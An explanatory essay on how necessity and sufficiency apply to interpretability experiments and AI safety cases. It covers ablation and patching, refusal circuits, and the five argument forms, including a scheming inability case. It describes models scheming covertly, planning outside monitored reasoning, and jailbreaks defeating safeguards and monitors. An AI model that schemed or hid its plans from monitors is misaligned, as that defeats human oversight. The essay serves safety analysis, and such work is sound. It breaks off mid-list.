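# Necessary and Sufficient Conditions in AI Safety Evidence

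## Necessary and sufficient conditions, and the experiments that test them

A condition is necessary for an event if the event never happens without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees the event. Scientists in many fields use these terms from logic to state what an experiment on causes has established. AI safety researchers make claims of both kinds. One team may argue that learning certain facts is necessary for an AI system to help anyone build a weapon. Another may argue that a course of training is sufficient to stop a system from deceiving its users. An experiment that supports either claim may have little bearing on the other.

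Fuel is necessary for a petrol car to run, because the car cannot run on an empty tank. It is not sufficient, because a car with a full tank and a flat battery will not start. Heavy rain is sufficient to wet an open street, but it is not necessary, since a burst water main can also wet the street.

Within a stated range of circumstances, X is necessary for Y if Y never occurs without X, and sufficient for Y if Y always occurs when X does. The range is part of the claim. For example, fuel is necessary for a petrol car to run, but not for cars in general, because electric cars run without it.

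X is necessary for Y exactly when the absence of X is sufficient for the absence of Y. For example, "no petrol car runs without fuel" and "an empty tank is enough to stop any petrol car" describe the same fact. This matters whenever someone hopes to prevent an outcome by removing something, because the plan works only if the thing removed is necessary for the outcome. Proof that it can produce the outcome does not show that it is necessary.

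A single counterexample refutes a claim that a condition is necessary or sufficient. Fuel isn't necessary if one car runs on an empty tank, and it isn't sufficient if one car with a full tank doesn't run. Confirming cases are weaker evidence. A hundred stalled cars with empty tanks fit the claim that fuel is necessary, but they establish it only for those hundred cars.

### Why most causes are neither

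Suppose investigators blame a house fire on an electrical short circuit. The short circuit was not sufficient for the fire, since it would not have started one without flammable material nearby. Nor are short circuits necessary for house fires, because lightning and arson start them too. The investigators' claim is still true, and the philosopher John Mackie explained why in the 1960s. The short circuit and the flammable material were together sufficient for the fire, but this combination was not necessary, since others could also have caused it. The short circuit was a necessary part of the combination, because the flammable material would not have caught fire by itself. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, short for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

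Most real-world causes are neither necessary nor sufficient for their effects. Smoking causes lung cancer, although many smokers never get it and some people who never smoked do. An effect usually has several possible causes, so no one of them is necessary. Each usually produces the effect only when other conditions are present, so it isn't sufficient either.

Whether a cause is necessary or sufficient depends on the range of conditions considered. A short circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a fire if we consider only houses with flammable material beside the wiring, on days with no lightning or arson, but it is neither across all houses on all days. A researcher who tests a cause under one fixed set of conditions can therefore get a clear result and still be wrong about what happens when the conditions vary.

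### Degrees of necessity and sufficiency

Strict necessary and sufficient conditions don't allow for chance, but most evidence comes as rates. Judea Pearl's *Probabilities of causation* (1999) defines a graded version of each condition. The probability of necessity, PN, is the probability that Y would not have happened without X, given that both happened. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the probability that Y would have happened with X, given that neither happened. PN is relevant to a court deciding whether a chemical caused a plaintiff's illness, and PS to a health official weighing what the chemical would do to people who are still healthy.

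Both quantities are counterfactual. Nobody can watch the same person on the same day both with and without the exposure, so in general even perfect data on rates do not fix PN or PS. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what rates do reveal, and under which assumptions. Two assumptions give simple formulas. There must be no confounding, meaning that the people with X and the people without it do not differ in some other way that affects Y. A coin toss that decides who gets X secures this. And X must never prevent Y in someone who would otherwise have had it. Write $p_1$ for the rate of Y among cases with X, and $p_0$ for the rate among cases without it. Then

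$$PN = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}, \qquad PS = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}.$$

Suppose 60% of workers who handle a solvent get a rash, against 5% of workers who do not, so $p_1 = 0.60$ and $p_0 = 0.05$. Suppose also that the solvent never prevents a rash. Then out of 100 workers, 5 would get a rash whether or not they were exposed, 55 would get one only if exposed, and 40 would stay well either way. If all 100 were exposed, 60 would get a rash, and 55 of those would have been spared without the solvent, so PN is 55/60, or 0.92. If none were exposed, 95 would have no rash, and the solvent would have given one to 55 of them, so PS is 55/95, or 0.58. The solvent is therefore close to necessary for the rashes of exposed workers, but it would produce a rash in only slightly more than half of the unexposed workers who have none.

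The pattern reverses when $p_1 = 0.99$ and $p_0 = 0.90$. PN falls to 0.09 and PS rises to 0.90, so the cause is usually sufficient for the effect but rarely necessary. Pearl concluded that necessity and sufficiency are independent aspects of causation and that an explanation of a particular event should draw on both. For example, a lit match and the oxygen in the room are equally necessary for a fire, but people name the match as the cause. Adding a lit match to a room without one nearly always starts a fire, because oxygen is nearly always present, whereas adding oxygen to an airless room rarely does, because someone is rarely striking a match.

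Strict necessity and sufficiency are the endpoints of these scales. If Y never occurs without X, $p_0$ is 0 and PN is 1. If Y always occurs with X, $p_1$ and PS are both 1.

The assumptions matter, though less when the effect is large. If the solvent might also protect a few people from a rash, the formulas give only the lowest possible values of PN and PS. In the example, Tian and Pearl's bounds then put PN between 0.92 and 1, and PS between 0.58 and 0.63. Confounding is worse, because the formula can then overestimate PN.

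### Removing, adding and restoring parts of a model

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. Training sets its behaviour by automatically adjusting the model's internal weights, often billions of them, until its predictions on a large body of text improve. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it, among other things, to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests.

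As the model processes a text, each layer computes lists of numbers called activations. A list may hold several thousand numbers and can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a line in this space along which some property of the text or the response varies. For instance, requests that a model will refuse might lie further along one line than requests it will answer.

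Researchers can read and overwrite every activation in a model, which they can't do in a brain. In ablation, they remove a component or a direction from the computation to see whether a behaviour stops. They may set a component's output to zero or to its average over many texts. To remove a direction $v$ of length one, they subtract from the activations $h$ the part that lies along $v$, leaving $h - (h \cdot v)\,v$. In steering, they add the direction, scaled by some strength $\alpha$, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, and see whether the behaviour appears.

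Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved Louvre counterpart and checks whether the model's preference has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this across the model shows where it handles the landmark's identity. Anything the prompts share, such as being in English or concerning a place, is the same in both runs, so the comparison does not show where the model handles it.

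Patching uses a clean run, which shows the behaviour, and a corrupted run, which lacks it, and can copy activations in either direction. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda give the usual reading, that noising tests whether activations are "necessary to maintain" a behaviour and denoising tests whether they are "sufficient to restore" it. They add that neither result implies the other. Extending this reading to ablation and steering gives a simple convention.

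| Experiment | What the researcher does | Condition it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removes a component or direction from a run that shows the behaviour | Necessity |
| Noising | Replaces part of a run that shows the behaviour with activations from one that does not | Necessity |
| Steering | Adds a direction to a run that lacks the behaviour | Sufficiency |
| Denoising | Restores part of the behaviour's activations in a run that lacks it | Sufficiency |

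Recent work uses this convention. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, labels noising "necessity" and denoising "sufficiency". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, tests necessity by ablation and sufficiency by patching a clean activation into a corrupted run.

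Barez and colleagues define sufficiency more strictly than they test it. They call a component sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. In a denoising run, the rest of the model is also active, processing the corrupted prompt, and it may supply much of what the behaviour needs. "Sufficient to restore" therefore means sufficient given what the rest of the model contributes, just as a short circuit is sufficient for a fire given flammable material.

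In a toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An early component copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the pair of words by writing "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already reflects the earlier component's output. Denoising the earlier component alone restores nothing. Noising identifies both, along with the representations of the two words. The denoising result is correct, but a researcher who read it as a list of the parts involved would miss most of the circuit.

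Removal tests that set activations to zero can put the model in a state it never enters in normal use, so a behaviour may stop because the model is malfunctioning in general. The documentation of *reward-lens* includes a warning about this, and the problem is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching between two natural prompts. Patching is more precise, but its results hold only for the kind of prompts in the experiment and only for the difference between them.

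Biologists have used the same two tests for much longer. To test necessity, they destroy a structure or disable a gene, and to test sufficiency, they stimulate a structure or isolate it. Christine Merlin and Steven Reppert removed the antennae of monarch butterflies, and the butterflies could no longer navigate, which showed that the antennae were necessary. They also shone light on the antennae alone, and the butterflies set their daily clocks about as well as butterflies in normal light. In later work they removed only one antenna, and the butterflies could still find their direction with whichever one remained. If the researchers had removed either antenna but never both, they might have concluded that antennae play no role in navigation.

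Testing a component in isolation comes closer to the strict definition of sufficiency given in the survey by Barez and colleagues. In 2005 Nakajima and colleagues put three clock proteins from a bacterium into a test tube with a source of chemical energy and nothing else from the cell. One of the proteins kept cycling between chemical states with a period of about 24 hours. Some biologists still distrust the terms. Yoshihara and Yoshihara have argued that "necessary and sufficient" misleads readers who take the words in their logical sense, and they proposed "indispensable and inducing" instead.

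### Two toy models of refusal

Suppose a language model has two internal parts, A and B, that both become active when it receives a harmful request and stay inactive when the request is harmless. In one version of the model, either part alone is enough to trigger a refusal, while in the other, both must be active.

| Experiment | Either part triggers refusal | Refusal takes both parts |
|---|---|---|
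| Harmful request, remove A | Still refuses | Stops refusing |
| Harmful request, remove A and B | Stops refusing | Stops refusing |
| Harmless request, add A | Refuses | Still answers |
| Harmless request, add A and B | Refuses | Refuses |

In the either-part model, A and B are each sufficient for refusal, and neither is necessary. Removing either one alone has no effect because the other still produces refusal. A researcher who tests each part separately therefore gets two null results and may conclude that neither part matters, even though removing both would stop the model from refusing. The null results correctly show that neither part is necessary, but they don't show that neither is involved.

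In the both-parts model, the results are reversed. Removing either part stops refusal, so each is necessary. Adding A to a harmless request does nothing because B is still inactive, so a researcher who relied on steering would miss a part that refusal requires. The steering result also depends on what is already active. If B had been active for some other reason, adding A would have produced a refusal, and A would have looked sufficient.

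Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same two patterns as an OR gate and an AND gate, and note that the OR pattern occurs in real models, where backup components can take over when a researcher disables the main one. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that, for idealised gates, noising cannot recover all the inputs of an OR gate and denoising cannot recover all the inputs of an AND gate. Both methods recover a third kind of gate, in which each input adds its own share to the result. Most automated searches for circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss redundant routes to the same behaviour.

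The order in which a search tests connections can even change which circuit it finds. A common procedure removes one connection at a time and permanently discards any whose removal makes no difference. If A and B form an OR gate, either is enough to produce the behaviour. When the procedure tests A first, removing it changes nothing, so A is discarded. The behaviour now depends on B alone, so B looks essential and stays. Testing B first would keep A instead, so two careful teams could publish different circuits for the same behaviour in the same model.

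Chen and colleagues looked for the three kinds of gate in GPT-2 small, an early, much-studied language model, as it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They labelled a connection OR if only denoising had found it and AND if only noising had. They then removed one or two connections leading into the same component and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Removing one connection to an AND gate had about as much effect as removing two, while removing one connection to an OR gate had little effect. The OR result partly follows from the labelling, because noising is itself a removal test and had already missed those connections. Their comparison with an earlier, hand-made map of the same circuit is more informative. The inputs of OR gates came almost entirely from components with the same function, as one would expect if they back each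 other up, while AND gates typically joined components with different functions.

Removing parts in combination would reveal an OR gate, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty parts make 190 pairs and over a million subsets. Running noising and denoising side by side, as Chen and colleagues recommend, takes far less work and detects both patterns, at least where the gates are this simple.

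### Averages and single prompts

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise a deeper objection to the convention, arguing that the usual experiments do not establish necessity at all. Following Pearl, they sort causal questions onto three rungs. Questions on the lowest rung are about whether two things go together, those on the middle rung are about what happens on average when someone changes one of them, and those on the top rung are about whether the outcome would have been different in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. An ablation experiment measures an average over a set of prompts, which puts it on the middle rung. Necessity, as Joshi and colleagues understand it, belongs on the top rung because it concerns individual cases, such as whether the model would have answered a particular prompt it refused if the component had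 been absent.

On their account, an average effect shows that researchers can use the component to shift the behaviour. It does not show that the behaviour depends on the component, let alone that the component is "the" mechanism, because other pathways may still be able to produce the same behaviour.

In an invented example, a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts, but only 45 after an ablation. The ablation may have ended 45 refusals and started none, or ended 55 and started 10 on prompts that the intact model had answered. The average effect is the same in both cases. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, the component was necessary for between 50% and 61% of the original refusals, and the two refusal rates alone cannot narrow that range or identify those refusals. The average effect therefore gives some information about individual cases, and more when the effect is large, but it falls well short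 of showing that refusal depends on the component.

This part of the objection is easy to address, because a researcher can run the same prompt through the same model twice, with the same random choices, once with the model intact and once with it ablated, and compare the two answers. Doctors can't make this comparison, since they can't both give a drug to a patient and withhold it at the same moment. Reporting the results prompt by prompt would separate the two stories above without extra experiments.

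Joshi and colleagues point out that a counterfactual needs a model of what stays fixed while one thing changes, and that patching alone does not supply one. Suppose a model has a backup part that becomes active only when the main part fails. If the main part is removed and everything downstream can respond, the model still refuses. If the main part is removed and the rest is frozen at its values from the intact run, the refusal disappears. Whether the main part was necessary for the refusal depends on which of these experiments the question refers to, and more data cannot settle that. The unfrozen run is the relevant one for predicting how the model will behave after the removal, while the frozen run is probably the relevant one for explaining what produced the original refusal. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching gives a true counterfactual answer, and they endorse testing with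 both noising and denoising as a practical step.

Averages can also hide failures of sufficiency. When Joshi and colleagues grant that an intervention is sufficient, they mean that it shifts the model's output on average. Steering that raises the refusal rate on harmless requests from 5% to 60% meets that standard, but it is not sufficient in the strict sense because the model still answers 40% of the requests.

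The convention is still a useful guide to which condition an experiment can test, but a removal experiment is better at refuting necessity than at establishing it. One refusal that persists after the removal shows that the component is not necessary over the range tested. To support necessity, the behaviour has to vanish on every prompt. An average rate of zero shows this, but only for those prompts and that way of removing the component, and it means little if the damaged model can no longer do anything else either. Similarly, an addition experiment refutes sufficiency if the behaviour fails to appear on even one prompt. In the invented example, the drop from 90 refusals to 45 is a large and useful finding, but the 45 that remain prove that refusal does not require the component.

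## Which safety arguments need which condition

A developer who wants to release an AI system has to show how experimental results support the claim that the system is safe. Some developers do this in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and railways and aviation use them too.

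The writer of a safety case starts from a broad claim, such as that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, and breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. At each step, the writer assumes that the narrower claims are enough to establish the broader one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) states these assumptions as explicit claims, many of which are that something is necessary or sufficient.

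*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety arguments by what keeps the system safe, and compares them to reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control) or honest (trustworthiness), or the head of the security firm may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference). Sorting arguments by the condition they need gives five forms instead.

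### Five forms of argument

An inability argument relies on what the model cannot do.

1. The harm never occurs unless the model has capability C. (C is necessary for the harm.)
2. The model lacks C.
3. Therefore the model will not cause the harm.

Google DeepMind published an argument of this form in 2025, concluding that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. If both are necessary, a model that lacks either one cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

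In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) looked for counterexamples to the first premise. DeepMind had supported that premise by claiming that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. But in July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. The crash was an accident and required no stealth, but a saboteur might cause a similar one deliberately. The reviewers' other main example is weaker because the losses fall below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after deploying faulty code.

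A safeguard argument accepts that the model could help to cause the harm and relies on something that prevents it.

1. On every input in scope, the protection prevents the harm. (The protection is sufficient to prevent it.)
2. The harm cannot arise in any way that falls outside that scope. (An input in scope is necessary for the harm.)
3. The protection stays in place.
4. Therefore the harm will not occur.

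*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) recommends inability arguments while a model lacks dangerous capabilities and safeguard arguments once it has them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through a safeguard argument for an imaginary developer whose assistant refuses dangerous requests and whose filters block them. Two of its main claims are that the safeguards keep the risk from one kind of misuse low, and that this misuse is "the only way" the assistant could raise the risk above the limit. An argument that protection is sufficient therefore also includes a claim about necessity, which even perfect test results for the safeguards would not support. Arguments from a model's trained good behaviour have the same form, with the training as the protection.

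In a detection argument, the developer expects to see the harm coming.

1. The harm never occurs without an earlier signal S. (S is necessary for the harm.)
2. The monitor raises an alarm whenever S occurs. (S is sufficient for an alarm.)
3. Every alarm leads to a response that stops the harm in time. (An alarm is sufficient for prevention.)
4. Therefore the harm will not occur.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, where a monitor can read it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe an argument that a model cannot fake good behaviour without revealing the plan in this reasoning. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of the bad plans that models write down. This is good evidence for the second premise, that the monitor catches written plans. It is not evidence for the first, that a model must write its plans down, because a model might be able to plan without writing anything.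 The third premise, that someone will act in time to prevent harm, can also fail. Goemans and colleagues propose watching for new kinds of cyberattack after release, but warn that an attack could do its damage before anyone responds and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

A repair argument applies when a model already shows the unwanted behaviour.

1. Removing component X stops the behaviour on every input in scope.
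2. No other route brings the behaviour back. (Together with the first premise, this makes X necessary for the behaviour, including after later changes to the model or its surroundings.)
3. Therefore the repaired model will not show the behaviour.

The component may be a direction, a part of a circuit or a body of knowledge. One example from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues is to erase a model's knowledge of bioweapons and then keep checking that the model has not relearned it. The checks are needed for the second premise, because a model that has lost some facts can regain them from further training or from a user who pastes them into a prompt.

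The last form is the critic's argument, from a vulnerability.

1. If the system is as safe as its developer claims, no input in scope leads to the harm.
2. This input is in scope, and it leads to the harm. (This route is sufficient for the harm.)
3. Therefore the developer's claim is false.

Much of the published criticism of AI safeguards takes this form. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports that several of the most capable models do not meet even a minimal standard of protection against widely available jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer tried to prevent.

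A counterexample has to contradict the claim in dispute. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain that red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, usually stop once harmful text appears. They rarely ask whether anyone could use the text, or how much a determined person could do with a search engine. Harmful text refutes the claim that the model never gives out dangerous information, but not the claim that the model makes nobody more dangerous.

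### One case and every case

| Argument | Condition it needs | What a single case can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The capability is necessary for the harm | Refute it: harm without the capability |
| Safeguard | The protection is sufficient to prevent the harm | Refute it: one harmful input gets through |
| Detection | The signal is necessary for the harm | Refute it: harm without the signal |
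| Repair | The component is necessary for the behaviour | Refute it: the behaviour returns without it |
| Vulnerability | One route is sufficient for the harm | Establish it |

Inability, safeguard, detection and repair arguments make claims about every case in their scope, but experiments test only some of those cases. One working jailbreak is therefore enough to refute a claim that a safeguard always holds, while blocking a thousand does not prove the claim, because an untried one might still work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean that the risk is low, especially if the team had little time or access.

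Developers can still support a claim about every case, but they need a reason to think that the untested cases resemble the tested ones or are less dangerous. In an example from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, experts choose requests that represent the whole route to harm, and the red team is more skilled than the attackers it stands in for. If the red team fails, weaker attackers will probably fail too. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues suggest a margin of safety for inability arguments. A model that fails an easy version of a dangerous task is unlikely to manage the real one, even after some improvement.

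### Tasks that stand in for a capability

Testers cannot safely ask a model to build a weapon or attack a power station, so they give it harmless proxy tasks meant to show whether it could. If success at the task is necessary for the capability, a model that fails lacks the capability, and if success is sufficient, a model that passes has it.

Suppose a developer worries that a model could support itself by earning money online, and wants to know whether it could run a small web shop at a profit for a month without human help. One possible task is to read a list of the week's deliveries and sales and work out how many of each item are left. A shopkeeper who can't do this will soon sell items that are out of stock, so failure suggests that the model can't run the shop. Passing is little evidence that it can, because a spreadsheet could also do this task but couldn't run a shop.

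Another possible task is to run a much larger shop at a profit for three months while suppliers raise their prices and customers dispute their bills. A model that succeeds could almost certainly run the small shop, but one that fails might still run it well, since the disputes or the larger stock may have caused the failure.

| Task | Model fails | Model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Count the stock (necessary) | Capability ruled out | Question still open |
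| Run a larger shop (sufficient) | Question still open | Capability shown |

Whether a task is necessary depends on what other tools the model can use. With stock-control software, the model no longer needs to count, so its failure at counting doesn't rule anything out. This is a practical problem because users keep finding new ways to connect models to other software, and a red team is unlikely to have found the best way.

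Inability arguments need tasks that test a necessary condition for the danger. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues state the premise that if a model cannot do the proxy tasks, it cannot carry out the dangerous strategies. Goemans and colleagues apply it to the risk that a model could help a technically minded amateur attack critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Their tasks are puzzles in which the model searches for hidden text in a computer system. One set tests whether it can find weaknesses, and another tests whether it can exploit them. Failing either set is supposed to rule out the risk, which makes sense if the attack requires both skills.

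Goemans and colleagues also describe proxy tasks as tasks on which performance is correlated with the capability, but correlation is weaker than necessity. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but some short people play it very well. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to check how well a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks, and suggest, for example, that it should explain more than 25% of the variation. That would improve on untested proxies, but it could leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained, so a model might fail the proxy task and still have the capability.

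A developer can also go wrong by using a very hard task to rule out a capability. The harder the task, the more likely the model is to fail it, and the weaker the evidence from its failure. Goemans and colleagues note that testers may have a commercial incentive to pick tasks that the model does badly on.

Even when the task is well chosen, the argument works only if the model failed because it could not succeed. Testers therefore use elicitation, such as better prompts, extra tools and fine-tuning, to bring out the most the model can do. Barrett and colleagues judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did not reliably show expert stealth on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim the argument needed, that Gemini lacked such stealth in real use.

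### Low probability instead of certainty

An obvious reply is that nobody demands certainty from an aircraft or a medicine. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues ask a safety case to show only that the chance of catastrophe is below some limit, such as 0.1%. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the claims in their template are simply true or false, and suggest giving each one a probability. The inability argument would then say that the model probably lacks C and that the harm is rare without it. With H for the harm,

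$$P(H) = P(C)\,P(H \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(H \mid \text{not } C).$$

Suppose the tests leave a 5% chance that the model has the capability, and that the chance of harm is 1% with it and 0.2% without it. The total chance of harm is then 0.05% + 0.19%, or 0.24%, which is over the limit. Most of this risk comes from routes that do not involve the capability, so even proof that the model lacks it would only lower the total to 0.2%.

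In this example, the capability is close to necessary by the graded measure defined earlier. Under that formula's assumptions, PN is 0.8, so 80% of the harms caused by models with the capability would not have happened without it. The release decision depends instead on how often harm occurs without the capability, and evidence that the capability leads to harm does not measure that rate.

Safeguard arguments can be graded too, and this changes what a jailbreak proves. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues treat safeguards as a cost in time. They write the yearly harm with assistant $A$ as

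$$R(A) = aD \int_0^\infty p_A(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the damage from each success, $f_T(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and $p_A(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$. The assistant's contribution to the risk is $R(A)$ minus the harm that would occur with no assistant at all.

Suppose there are 200 attempts a year. With an unprotected assistant, anyone who persists for three months succeeds, and 10% of attackers would persist that long, so 20 succeed. Safeguards add three months of searching for jailbreaks, and only 2% would persist for six months, so 4 succeed. If 3 would have succeeded without any AI, the safeguards cut the assistant's contribution from 17 successes to 1. The safeguards may be sufficient to keep the expected harm below the limit, but they are not sufficient in the strict sense, because anyone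 who persists for six months still succeeds.

A single jailbreak does not refute this graded claim, but one that is easy to use and spreads widely might. In Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues' argument, the developer therefore keeps testing after release and fixes any dangerous weakness within a month. In their example simulation, the risk crosses the limit three months after someone finds a jailbreak that works on almost any question.

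The weak point of graded arguments is the source of their numbers. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical limit because they think nobody can yet reliably check whether an AI model meets one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a safety case with a target of 1 in 10,000 and lists the lack of any derivation for that figure as an open problem.

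### Several imperfect protections

A developer can also combine several protections, none of them sufficient alone. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one protection that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently and harm requires all of them to fail, the chance of harm is $0.1^{10}$, or 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with only one of the ten.

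Redundancy helps a safeguard argument because several barriers make a harm harder to cause, but it hurts a repair argument because a behaviour with several routes is hard to remove. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues compare the barriers to separate brakes on each wheel of a car, where the driver can still brake if one cable snaps. AI protections are often less separate. If one AI model watches another and both learned from similar data, they may make the same mistakes, and a single jailbreak may defeat both.

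Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two safeguards miss the same action, using 560 actions that a protective system ought to block, such as deleting a company's database. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, so when one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. A judge paired with a list of fixed rules missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems safe, by reasoning rather than experiment, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of their weaknesses.

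Testing each protection separately cannot reveal this, so evidence that several protections are jointly sufficient has to come from testing them all together. Those tests should include people trying to defeat the combination. Yang used a fixed set of actions, but an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that no rule matched, then look for wording that also got past the judge.

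## Backup parts and misleading patches in a language-model circuit

A repair argument needs evidence that removing part of a model stops a behaviour and that no other part brings it back. Interpretability researchers have looked hardest for such evidence in a harmless behaviour of GPT-2 small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They call the task indirect object identification, after Mary's grammatical role. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the behaviour to a circuit, a small set of connected parts that together produce it.

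GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that copy information from one position in a text to another. The circuit contains 26 of them and works in three main steps. Some heads detect that John appears twice. Others pass this information to a third group, the name movers, which then skip John and copy the remaining name to the output.

The model gives every possible next word a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Wang and colleagues found that the score for "Mary" was on average 3.56 higher than the score for "John". A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

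### Three heads and their backups

To find the heads that write the answer, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output in turn with its output on a similar sentence about three unrelated people. They held the other heads at their original values to isolate that head's direct effect. Three name movers stood out, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 by layer and position. The team then removed all three at once, setting each to its average output over sentences with unrelated names, and let the rest of the model recompute. The gap fell by only 5%.

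Some other heads that normally contributed little began to copy Mary's name, and Wang and colleagues labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". The circuit's negative heads, which normally lower the right name's score, lowered it less, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise it. The team guessed that the backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a model at random, but did not test this.

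Invented numbers show how the two changes can hide the name movers' role.

| Contribution to the gap | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +3.0 | 0 |
| Negative heads | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| All other heads | +2.0 | +3.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.3 |

The name movers supply 3.0 points of the gap, but removing them shrinks it by only 0.2 points, because the negative heads make up for 1.3 points of the loss and the other heads for 1.5. Ablation measures a part's contribution minus whatever the rest of the model makes up for. A researcher who took the 0.2 as the name movers' contribution would understate it by a factor of 15.

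The 5% result is still the right one to use in a repair argument, because it shows that removing the three heads would not work as a repair.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their circuit was sufficient. They kept its 26 heads, replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, and found that 87% of the gap remained. They call this property faithfulness. The model's other layers kept running, so the heads were sufficient only in combination with those layers. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came even closer to the full model's gap, so a high faithfulness score does not show that a circuit includes every route to the behaviour.

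A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit is complete, both should do equally well afterwards. They nearly did when the team removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when the team searched for the sets of heads whose removal would cause the most disagreement, the circuit's gap differed from the full model's by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original gap. The 26 heads therefore do not fully explain how the model does the task.

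### One circuit, many scores

The 87% also depends on how the team removed the other heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes to the method. When they removed individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose to "well over 100%", meaning the circuit's output favored Mary more strongly than the full model's did. This was worrying because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections, so the new version tested their claim more directly.

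The score fell when Miller and colleagues replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of an average, and when they removed heads at every word position instead of only the positions outside the circuit. It also depended on which name came first in the sentence. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

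The score even depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit's average gap is 2 and the model's is 2.25, which gives a score of 89%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores.

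Some of these differences arise because the methods test different claims. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny model whose workings are known exactly because a program wrote its weights from a simple algorithm. One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information and breaks the model, so the connection looks necessary. Replacing it with its value on another input does no harm, since the positions are the same in both. The connection is necessary if working out positions is part of the task, and researchers have to decide whether it is before they choose an ablation.

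For the sentence about Mary and John, zero ablation would also remove the information that a name should come next, while averaging over similar sentences preserves it. The 87% is therefore evidence that the circuit can choose between the names when the rest of the model supplies that information.

### Patches that open an unused route

Ablation can miss a part that the model uses, and patching can pick out a part that it does not use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda explain the patching error using a network that has three internal units and outputs its input number unchanged.

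- Unit 1 copies the input, but the output ignores it.
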